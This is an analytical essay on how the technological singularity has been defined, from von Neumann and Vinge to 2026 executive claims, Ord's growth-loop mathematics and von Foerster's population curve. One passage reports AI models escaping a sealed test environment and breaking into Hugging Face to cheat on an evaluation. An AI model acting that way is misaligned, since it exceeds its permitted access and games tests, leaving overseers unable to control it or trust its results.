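# When accelerating change counts as a singularity: definitions, boundaries and human identity

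## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed threshold or period in which accelerating technological change breaks with all earlier human history. Most current accounts centre on artificial intelligence, though some rely on enhanced human minds or on technology in general. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. Its proponents have never settled what would count as its beginning, which did little harm while the event seemed decades away. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that it was near or had already started, but their statements did not agree.

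### The claims of 2026

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, closed the company's developer conference in May with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". The two remarks seem inconsistent, since foothills come before a mountain and an era that we are in has already begun, but he may count the approach to the singularity as part of it.

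Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and then, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to an online post about that incident and other advances. He had been making the same claim since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

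In an interview released on 6 December, Altman again placed the singularity in the future. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) records him saying that San Francisco's technologists are right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". This is consistent with his July statement only if he used the word differently, which he may have. In December he was worried about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help, and he described it as a button that nobody had yet pushed. If the singularity begins at that point, "eve" is a fair description, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, as Axios noted in August. If the singularity is a time of very fast AI-driven discovery, July's "in" is at least arguable. Altman did not say which he meant on either occasion.

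Journalists had to supply their own definitions, which differed. On 27 July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez, covering the same sentence of Altman's, described AI that surpasses humans. In December, Stanciuc wrote of change that happens too fast for people to follow. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, wrote of AI that transcends human control and comprehension, and added that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. These are four separate tests, and an AI system that rewrote its own code under close supervision would pass ABC News' test but fail Sanders's.

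The sceptics have the same problem. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, denied that the singularity had come because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not set their own goals or sustained themselves. They were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. That is a good objection to a claim about machine autonomy, but Altman may not have been making one. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argue that Altman is wrong. They argue partly, according to the summary in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so there is no single scale on which machines could overtake humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom The Week also quotes, made the more basic complaint that none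 of the executives "has actually defined what they mean". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, mostly avoids the problem because he prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", which describes a curve and implies no threshold.

### From von Neumann to Altman

The earliest well-known use of the word is second-hand. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In this sense of the word, anything that ended ordinary human affairs would count as a singularity, whether or not it involved thinking machines.

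In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". On Good's account, the threshold is crossed when the first such machine is built, which he thought more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century.

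Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the two ideas together at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and lists four ways it could happen: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected our existing models of the world to fail at that point, which is a separate criterion based on prediction.

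Vinge noticed that he was departing from von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was "the essence of the Singularity", and without it we would merely get a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. A century that brought cheap fusion, cures for most diseases and settlements on Mars, but no mind above the human level, might count as a singularity for von Neumann but would not for Vinge.

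Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a wide public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He treats the singularity as a period, though he attaches a year to it. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with their machines around 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by then "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". For Kurzweil, the crossing is therefore a merger with machines that multiplies intelligence by a specific amount. That figure is of limited help because nobody has a scale for measuring effective intelligence.

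*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), a blog post from June of that year, describes a singularity with no visible crossing. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explains that "takeoff" in AI circles means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and places Altman among those who expect it to be slow. Altman concedes that researchers using AI tools to build better AI is only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit." People are amazed that a machine can write a paragraph, soon wonder when it will write a novel, and come to take each new advance for granted. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity in an unmistakable break.

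Sources disagree about where the metaphor comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces it to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it tends to infinity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, traces it to black holes, where the event horizon hides whatever lies beyond it and lets nothing come back. Von Neumann's phrase "essential singularity" is some evidence against Eden's account, since it is a standard term in the theory of complex functions. But later writers, including Altman, clearly do have black holes in mind. The choice of image affects what people look for. Those who have the mathematical image in mind look for a quantity heading towards infinity, while those who think of black holes look for a failure of foresight or a point of no return.

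### Nine meanings and three common features

*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, is the fullest classification of these usages. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and remarked that many writers combine several of them, including Vinge in the essay that Sandberg credits with coining the term. The definitions in the table are Sandberg's, and the last column lists what an observer would look for under each one.

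| Sandberg's meaning | The idea | What one would observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Steady or rising percentage growth in technology and output |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Shorter gaps between generations of tools, with the old tools doing part of the work |
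| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | AI systems producing more capable successors, with gains that build on one another |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates a smarter-than-human mind | A system that beats the best people across nearly all intellectual work |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Good forecasters doing no better than guessing, at shorter and shorter range |
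| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Posthumans, AI systems or some merged "superorganism" taking over humanity's role |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Worsening system-wide shocks, followed by a different pattern of growth |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is its midpoint | The largest yearly gains ever recorded, then smaller ones |
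| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time | A measured curve that steepens towards one fixed date |

Some of these definitions conflict. In the inflexion-point view, the singularity is the moment when change begins to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what Musk and Altman appear to mean. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, yet critics often assume that every version involves a literal infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Sandberg considers the three main groups of definitions to be accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

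After years of conferences and an edited volume of essays with rebuttals, Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features. The first is superintelligence, meaning minds so far above ours that an IQ score would be meaningless for them. The second is acceleration in some quantity, such as computation per dollar or economic output. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in human history. Eden and his co-editors had left superintelligence out of the definition in their 2013 volume because they thought the rest of the definition implied it.

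This is a useful description of the literature but a weaker criterion, because for each feature there is an account that does without it. Von Neumann's remark, on Vinge's reading, lacks superintelligence. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which machines overtake people without any acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose essay Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to treat its arrival as more important than earlier jumps in complexity. Altman's "one smooth curve" also leaves little room for discontinuity, and Eden allows the discontinuity to last anything from a few hours to several decades. A change that takes decades may well be a turning point, but few people living through it would experience it as a break.

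Eden also warns that "singularity" refers to two very different prospects. The first is that machines become superintelligent, and writers on it mostly discuss the danger. The second is that people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and writers on it mostly discuss the end of disease and ageing. Vinge allowed for both and thought the human route was probably easier. The distinction matters for dating a singularity, because an observer who watches only AI laboratories could miss one that came through medicine.

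### An event or a period, in one place or everywhere

Vinge's singularity is an event. He thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and he separated it from the symptoms of its approach, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. Hassabis's era is a period, as is the condition Pesce (2026) describes in *Peri-Singular*. Pesce recalls that Vinge called him a "Gradualist" for expecting a long run-up, and he now sees a gradient with no clear edge. The phrase "we are in the singularity" makes sense if the singularity is a period but little sense if it is an event, while "on the eve" suits an event better. A period also needs an end as well as a beginning, and none of the 2026 statements indicates how one would know that it was over.

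Accounts of the singularity also differ in how fast the change happens. Sandberg distinguishes changes on the timescales of computers, hardware development, human lives and history. In practice, a slow event can be hard to tell apart from a fast period.

Definitions also differ on where a singularity occurs. Sandberg separates a local singularity, in which one system or small group leaps ahead in capability, from a global one that involves the whole economy. *Tech company singularities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an unusually concrete local version. It describes a "fully general tech company", which could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year's effort if its board and chief executive chose to. A firm meets this definition if it has the ability, whether or not it uses it. That makes the idea precise but hard to check, because a company that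 had the ability and didn't use it might look like any other from outside.

Local and global criteria could give dates many years apart. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and governments have to build expertise. Someone who measures AI research and someone who measures national income could then agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the singularity had started.

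### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Nearly every account relies on some claim about growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth, a term people often use loosely to mean very fast growth, adds the same percentage in every period, so the time it takes to double never changes. In super-exponential growth, the percentage itself keeps rising without limit. Suppose three quantities start at 100. The first gains 100 every year, the second grows by 100 per cent every year, and the third grows by 100 per cent in its first year, 200 per cent in its second, 300 per cent in its third, and so on.

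| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,200 | 72,000 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 102,400 | 3,991,680,000 |

The growth curves in the table are indistinguishable after one year and very far apart after ten, but every value is finite and would remain so in any later year. Only singular growth, a special class of super-exponential growth, would pass every finite level before a fixed date. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is super-exponential but not singular in that sense. As Sandberg reports it, a successful technology attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

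No point on a plain exponential curve is special. In the middle column, the quantity has doubled since last year and will double again by next year, and this is as true in year 2 as in year 9. Altman makes the same observation, as reassurance, when he writes that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". It also means that if progress really is exponential, we cannot tell from the curve alone when the singularity began, and we need some other criterion to set a threshold.

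Human ability is the obvious threshold, and Sandberg's linear takeover scenario shows that machines could cross it without accelerating growth. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year from a very low start, so machines pass humans in a definite year. Sandberg suggests this would probably still feel sudden, because people are poor at noticing differences between minds well below their own level.

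S-shaped growth is nearly exponential at first, so it is impossible to tell from a few years of strong growth whether a slowdown is near.

### Four questions for any criterion

A criterion is a condition that must be met for the singularity to have begun or ended. People have proposed several, and four questions help in judging them.

One way to compare definitions of the singularity is by whether they fix a date, at least to the nearest decade. Good's criterion does in principle, because it picks out the day somebody switches on the first ultraintelligent machine, though people could argue over which machine that was. Defining the singularity as "the era that we're in" gives no date.

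People living through a singularity might not be able to tell that it had happened. In remarks that The Week quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole. The traveller crosses the event horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, but "everything still seems the same as before". A criterion of that kind could be correct and still be useless to the people it concerns. An inflexion point has a milder form of the same problem, since it can be detected only after growth has been slowing for a while.

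Whether a change counts as a singularity may depend on the measure. In December, Altman said he expected AI to push prices down so far that "GDP may go down" while people's quality of life goes up a lot, as quoted by Sanders. If he is right, a criterion based on economic output would show a slump during the change it was supposed to detect, while one based on health or scientific discovery would show a boom.

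A definition of the singularity may wrongly include earlier episodes. Eden lists as unsettled whether the singularity is unique. Von Neumann's wording is especially open to this problem, because human affairs as people knew them have already ended more than once. Altman remarks that many modern jobs would seem fake to a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago. For that farmer, the industrial revolution would easily fit von Neumann's wording, as the invention of farming would have for earlier hunter-gatherers. One can accept that there have been several singularities, but then one can't call the next one a break with all earlier history.

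## Growth that reaches infinity in finite time

The strictest criterion requires some quantity, such as machine intelligence, to grow to infinity in finite time. On a graph, the quantity climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, without crossing it. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, calls this the strong definition and contrasts it with a weak one, which only requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence. The strong definition is attractive because nobody has to agree on a threshold. If machine intelligence goes to infinity, it passes any level someone might choose, so a strong singularity seems to satisfy every weaker definition as well.

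### The missing knee

An ordinary exponential curve never becomes vertical, but much popular writing treats it as if it does. A graph in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book, marks the "knee of the curve". Kurzweil uses the term for the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive, and he thought technology was then reaching it.

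The knee of an exponential curve, the point where it seems to turn sharply upward, depends on how the graph is drawn. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and is plotted from year 0 to year 10, with a vertical axis just tall enough for the last value. The line looks nearly flat until about year 7, then rises steeply. If the plot is extended to year 20 and the axis is rescaled to fit, the bend moves to about year 17 and year 7 looks flat. Modis (2012) notes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies by the same factor, the curve is a straight line with no bend. Because 2^(t+3) = 8 × 2^t, shifting the curve three years earlier has the same effect as multiplying it by eight, so a change of units can make any year look like any other.

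In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted the pace of major events in 1800, his graph would have put the singularity in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, concedes that an exponential looks the same everywhere but denies that this matters. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, even though it followed the same curve.

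This is a fair reply, but it abandons the idea that the curve itself has a knee. The second stretch was special because of the number of people it reached, which one learns by studying people rather than the curve. Kurzweil's own parable in *The Six Epochs* works the same way. Lily pads on a lake keep doubling, and when they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, the owner feels safe enough to go on holiday. Seven doublings later, they have covered the whole lake and killed the fish. The last week or two are dramatic because the lake is finite, and on an endless lake no doubling would differ from the others.

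### How an equation produces a date

A real asymptote needs stronger feedback than an exponential has. Let A be the quantity in question and dA/dt the speed at which it grows. The usual family of models sets

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant and r describes the returns to having more A. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. When r lies between 0 and 1, growth is slower than that; an r of one half makes A rise with the square of time. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed.

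When r = 2, for example, calculus shows that the reciprocal 1/A falls at the constant rate k, so it reaches zero at a finite time. As 1/A approaches zero, A grows past every finite number. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, the solution is A = 10/(10 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 10. A first doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years.

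For other values of r above 1, the quantity 1/A^(r−1) likewise falls steadily to zero. If A starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time 1/((r − 1)k). With k still at 0.1, that is year 5 for an r of 3, year 100 for an r of 1.1, and year 1,000 for an r of 1.01. Weak increasing returns therefore delay the singularity a great deal but don't prevent it.

Whether AI research could have such returns is an empirical question, but Kendiukhov's model illustrates the mechanism. Human engineers improve AI at a constant percentage rate until it matches them. After that the AI does the engineering, so its level enters the growth equation twice and r rises from 1 to 2. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and people start out 100 times ahead, AI matches them after ten years and its level reaches infinity about two years later. Kendiukhov offers these numbers only as an illustration, since nobody can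 measure the human lead to within several powers of ten.

### Super-exponential growth with no asymptote

In the kA^r family, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this doesn't hold for growth in general. He replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A) and asks how long A takes to reach infinity. At level A the growth rate is f(A), so a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the integral is finite, it equals the time until the singularity, and if it is infinite, there is no singularity. Ord calls this test the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, because otherwise growth could stall before A reaches infinity.

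For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is exactly 1, so A reaches infinity at time 1. For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach a given value is the natural logarithm of that value, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time. The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. The percentage growth rate of A is then log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach A is the logarithm of the logarithm of A, which also has no upper limit, so A still never reaches infinity in finite time. Starting from about 2.7, A reaches a one followed by a hundred zeros at time 5.4 and a one followed by 10^100 zeros at time 231.

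Ord thinks such a function could arise in practice. If A is the number of AI researchers at work, and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil used a similar argument about the value of computer networks in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form partly because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

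The gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow, however. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1, as in A(log A)^1.01, brings back the asymptote. The rest of Ord's analysis shows why the gap is more than a curiosity.

### Feedback loops take time

Differential equations treat feedback as instantaneous, as if any improvement in an AI immediately made it improve itself faster. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy the better model first. Ord compares this delay to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. For AI, each step may take months or years.

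If growth happens in steps of fixed duration, it can't reach infinity in finite time, because only finitely many steps fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The rule f(A) = A² produces a singularity in continuous time, but only doubly exponential growth when A jumps once per loop. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found the same thing in models of innovation where new things arise from combinations of old ones. The step-by-step versions of their equations have no singularity and can be run past the date when the continuous versions reach infinity.

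This leaves one way to reach infinity, which is for the steps to get shorter. Ord calls the time needed for one trip round the loop the generation time, and he proves a theorem about it. Growth through such a loop is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains add up to more than any finite limit.

He names the first after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. An example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions. In it, human researchers double computing speed every two years until AI takes over their work. The AI runs on the computers it improves, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next one. The doublings then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

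After ten doublings on this schedule, computers are about a thousand times faster than at the start, and the researchers have 17 hours for the next generation. After twenty doublings, they have one minute to design, manufacture and install it. Chip factories don't work that fast. Ord raises the same difficulty and adds that each doubling has needed more labour and capital than the last.

If the generation times shrink too slowly, their sum grows without limit. Suppose the first loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The researchers complete about 12,000 loops in the first ten years and 272 million in the first twenty, but never infinitely many. Ord shows that the size of the gains matters much less than this schedule. With these loop times, there is no singularity even if every loop multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years,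 which is slightly less, there is a singularity even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to A.

The second condition can fail too. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) imagines an AI that improves itself forever, with each improvement half the size of the last. It never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Even if such a system made infinitely many improvements in a finite time, it would not reach a singularity.

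Doubling time is more familiar than generation time but cannot replace it. If each new model takes six months, but the first is ten times better than its predecessor, the next a hundred times and the next a thousand times, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at six months and A remains finite.

Ord doubts that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software scaffold around a model in seconds, but such improvements are a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out. Training a better base model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. On his account, a strong feedback loop normally produces super-exponential growth without an asymptote. The argument seems hard to refute, since it assumes only that every loop takes some minimum time.

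### What the number measures

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess ratings. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, so their odds against a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Walsh complains more generally that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when one takes logarithms, and nobody knows which scale for intelligence is the natural one.

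The strict criterion depends less on the choice of measure than its rivals do. Taking the logarithm of a doubly exponential quantity gives an exponential, and taking it again gives a straight line. But the logarithm of 10/(10 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 10. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same time.

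Many measures are not similar in this sense. Suppose a program gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong today, and this error rate falls steadily by one percentage point a month, reaching zero in month ten. The average number of tasks per mistake then rises from 10 to 11.1 after one month and 12.5 after two, reaches 100 in month nine and becomes infinite in month ten. These values are ten times those of the earlier singular curve.

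Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, which disappears when they measure with different coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates. The singularity at the black hole's centre remained whatever coordinates they used, which makes it an essential singularity.

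This matters for the time horizon, one of the most closely watched measures of AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as 4 minutes and describes an exponential rise on METR's plot up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the rise to become super-exponential, reasoning that an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months.

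If that is right, the time horizon could become infinite for an undramatic reason. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI could do the kinds of task in the test at any length, though METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, so its tests would stop being able to measure the horizon long before it became infinite. Ord points out that such an AI might still be unable to learn on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity, and that another AI could do the same tasks with much less computing power. The claim that a strong singularity brings every other kind with it therefore holds only for thresholds on the same scale. An AI with an infinite time horizon could still fall short of human intelligence, in which case it would meet the strict criterion but not the weak one.

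### Why growth data cannot settle it

The table compares three quantities that start at 1. The singular one is 10/(10 − t) and the exponential one is e^(0.1t), and both initially grow at a rate of 10 per cent a month. The third grows by 10 per cent in its first month, 20 per cent in its second, 30 per cent in its third, and so on.

| Month | Singular | Exponential | Steadily rising rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
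| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.5 | 33.5 |
| 10 | no finite value | 2.7 | 67 |

At month 2 the singular and exponential curves differ by about 2 per cent, less than the error in any existing measure of AI capability. By month 5, halfway through the period, they have clearly separated. An observer who announced a singularity at that point because growth was speeding up would be right about the first column but wrong about the last. The last column looks much more alarming until the singular curve overtakes it in the final week.

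Ord gives growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent a month as an example of a pattern that people might take for a singularity. If this pattern continued, the quantity would be about 310 times its starting value after a year and 81 million times after two, but it would still be finite in every later month. In a continuous approximation, it grows as e^(0.05t²), where the growth rate rises in proportion to time. To reach infinity in finite time, the growth rate has to rise in proportion to something that is itself growing explosively.

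More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because the blow-up condition depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity. Suppose A follows the singular curve until it reaches 1,000, a few hours before the end of month ten, and then grows at a constant, enormous percentage rate. A never becomes infinite in finite time, but every measurement up to that moment is the same as if it did. Slow growth now doesn't rule out a singularity either, since returns might improve later. Ord therefore treats increasing returns over some range as weak evidence for singular growth, and decreasing returns as weak evidence against it.

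Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. This finding concerns past growth and is compatible with every column of the table except the exponential one.

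Estimated singularity dates are also unreliable. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the accelerating pace of 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, and got a singularity in 2029. Using another list of milestones, they got 2027. They warn that such dates have large statistical errors and shift with the last data point.

Ord suggests monitoring the loop directly, and thinks governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training base models and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If a company's generation time stopped falling, the company could still make extremely fast progress, but it would not be heading for an asymptote unless that time began falling again.

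### The objection that nothing becomes infinite

Many people think all of this is beside the point because no physical quantity can reach infinity. Walsh begins his case against the singularity by noting that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. The function 1/(1 − t) has a singularity at t = 1, whereas many proponents argue only for something like 2^t, which never has one. Kurzweil also says in *The Six Epochs* that growth rates will remain finite, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the computing capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second, which is finite even though it might look infinite to us.

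People who build singular models mostly accept this too. They reply that a model must fail where it reaches infinity. Sandberg draws a comparison with gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, and physicists take these as signs of where the theories stop applying. Hyperbolic growth could fit the facts very well for a while and then give way to something else. Ord adds that a hyperbola that fits only briefly might still fit across a huge range of capabilities, since most of the climb happens near the end.

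I find this convincing as a defence of the models, but less so as a defence of the dates they produce. Bellina and colleagues note that people read a model's singularity either as a sign that growth must soon slow down or as a sign that a great transformation is coming. The equations support neither reading, because they include no resource limits or new technologies. The date on which they reach infinity therefore doesn't indicate when either would take effect. Heinz von Foerster's curve for world population, published in 1960, reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is still finite.

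A criterion that requires a literal infinity can be met only on scales like the time horizon, where an infinite value causes no problem. A usable version would have to define the singularity as the period during which some broad measure of capability follows a curve that would reach infinity in finite time. Nobody could confirm that this period had begun until much of it had passed.

### S-curves and the inflexion point

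Runaway growth usually gives way to an S-curve. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which the speed of growth is proportional both to the amount already there and to the room that remains. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows exponentially at first, fastest when the field is half full, and then more and more slowly. Modis calculates that the curve and its matching exponential differ visibly, by about 15 per cent, when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. At the midpoint, the exponential is twice as high.

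Modis uses this against Kurzweil. In three cases (American oil production, transistors per chip and world population), he finds that the point people might call the knee came at 7 to 13 per cent of the eventual ceiling. That leaves at most a fourteenfold increase, which he considers too small to be alarming. Three examples are weak evidence for a general law, though, and a fourteenfold increase in intelligence might be very alarming.

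The inflexion-point definition places the singularity at the midpoint of such a curve. Sandberg traces it to Modis and to the Extropian FAQ, a transhumanist text. Its merits are that it requires nothing infinite and picks out a single date with a clear meaning, the time of fastest change. In Modis's version, the baby-boom generation will have seen more change than any generation before or after it.

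*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) fits a logistic curve to 27 historical milestones and finds a midpoint at about 1990. Sandberg cites a similar study of discoveries in physics, by D. J. LePoire, with a midpoint in 1925. If the midpoint marks the singularity, it has already happened. But Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to a list of milestones much like the 2024 paper's, and their curve ends in 2029. Whether the singularity is in the past or the future therefore depends on the choice of curve.

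The midpoint also depends heavily on the scale. The logarithm of a logistic curve bends downwards from the start and has no inflexion point. Converting chess strength to Elo ratings preserves an asymptote but not a midpoint.

Technologies also tend to come in succession. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models AI as a series of S-curves, each with its own inflexion point, in which a breakthrough restarts growth whenever the previous approach runs out. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows the risk of announcing an inflexion point. Using METR's data, it dated the one for base models to just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It predicted that reasoning would soon reach its own inflexion point and then plateau. The paper appeared in February, but Epoch AI reported acceleration in April, and METR's plot was still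 rising exponentially in May.

Ord's picture of an intelligence explosion combines most of these shapes. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, capability nears a ceiling, which might come from the hardware, the algorithms, the training data or the nature of intelligence itself, making the whole curve S-shaped.

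This path has no asymptote. The obvious candidates for the singularity are the start of the super-exponential phase, the arrival at machine speed and the midpoint of the final S-curve, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose one over the others. It also does not measure the danger. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. An exponential curve that runs ten times faster is still exponential, so a test based only on the curve's shape would miss the change.

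## Thresholds in population and economic output

World population and economic output are almost the only measures of human activity with estimates going back thousands of years, so most attempts to find a singularity in real data use one or the other. Some researchers fit a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Others choose a growth rate, such as 30 per cent a year, and ask whether the world has reached it.

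### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The usual models assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster's group thought the opposite might hold for a species that can communicate, because people can form coalitions and act together against nature. They let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people, fitted the resulting equation to the estimates, and got

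N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent. N becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people and was using the equation to get attention. The group did take the trend seriously. They gave the date a margin of five and a half years and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve was less impressive when run backwards, reaching a single person, their hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

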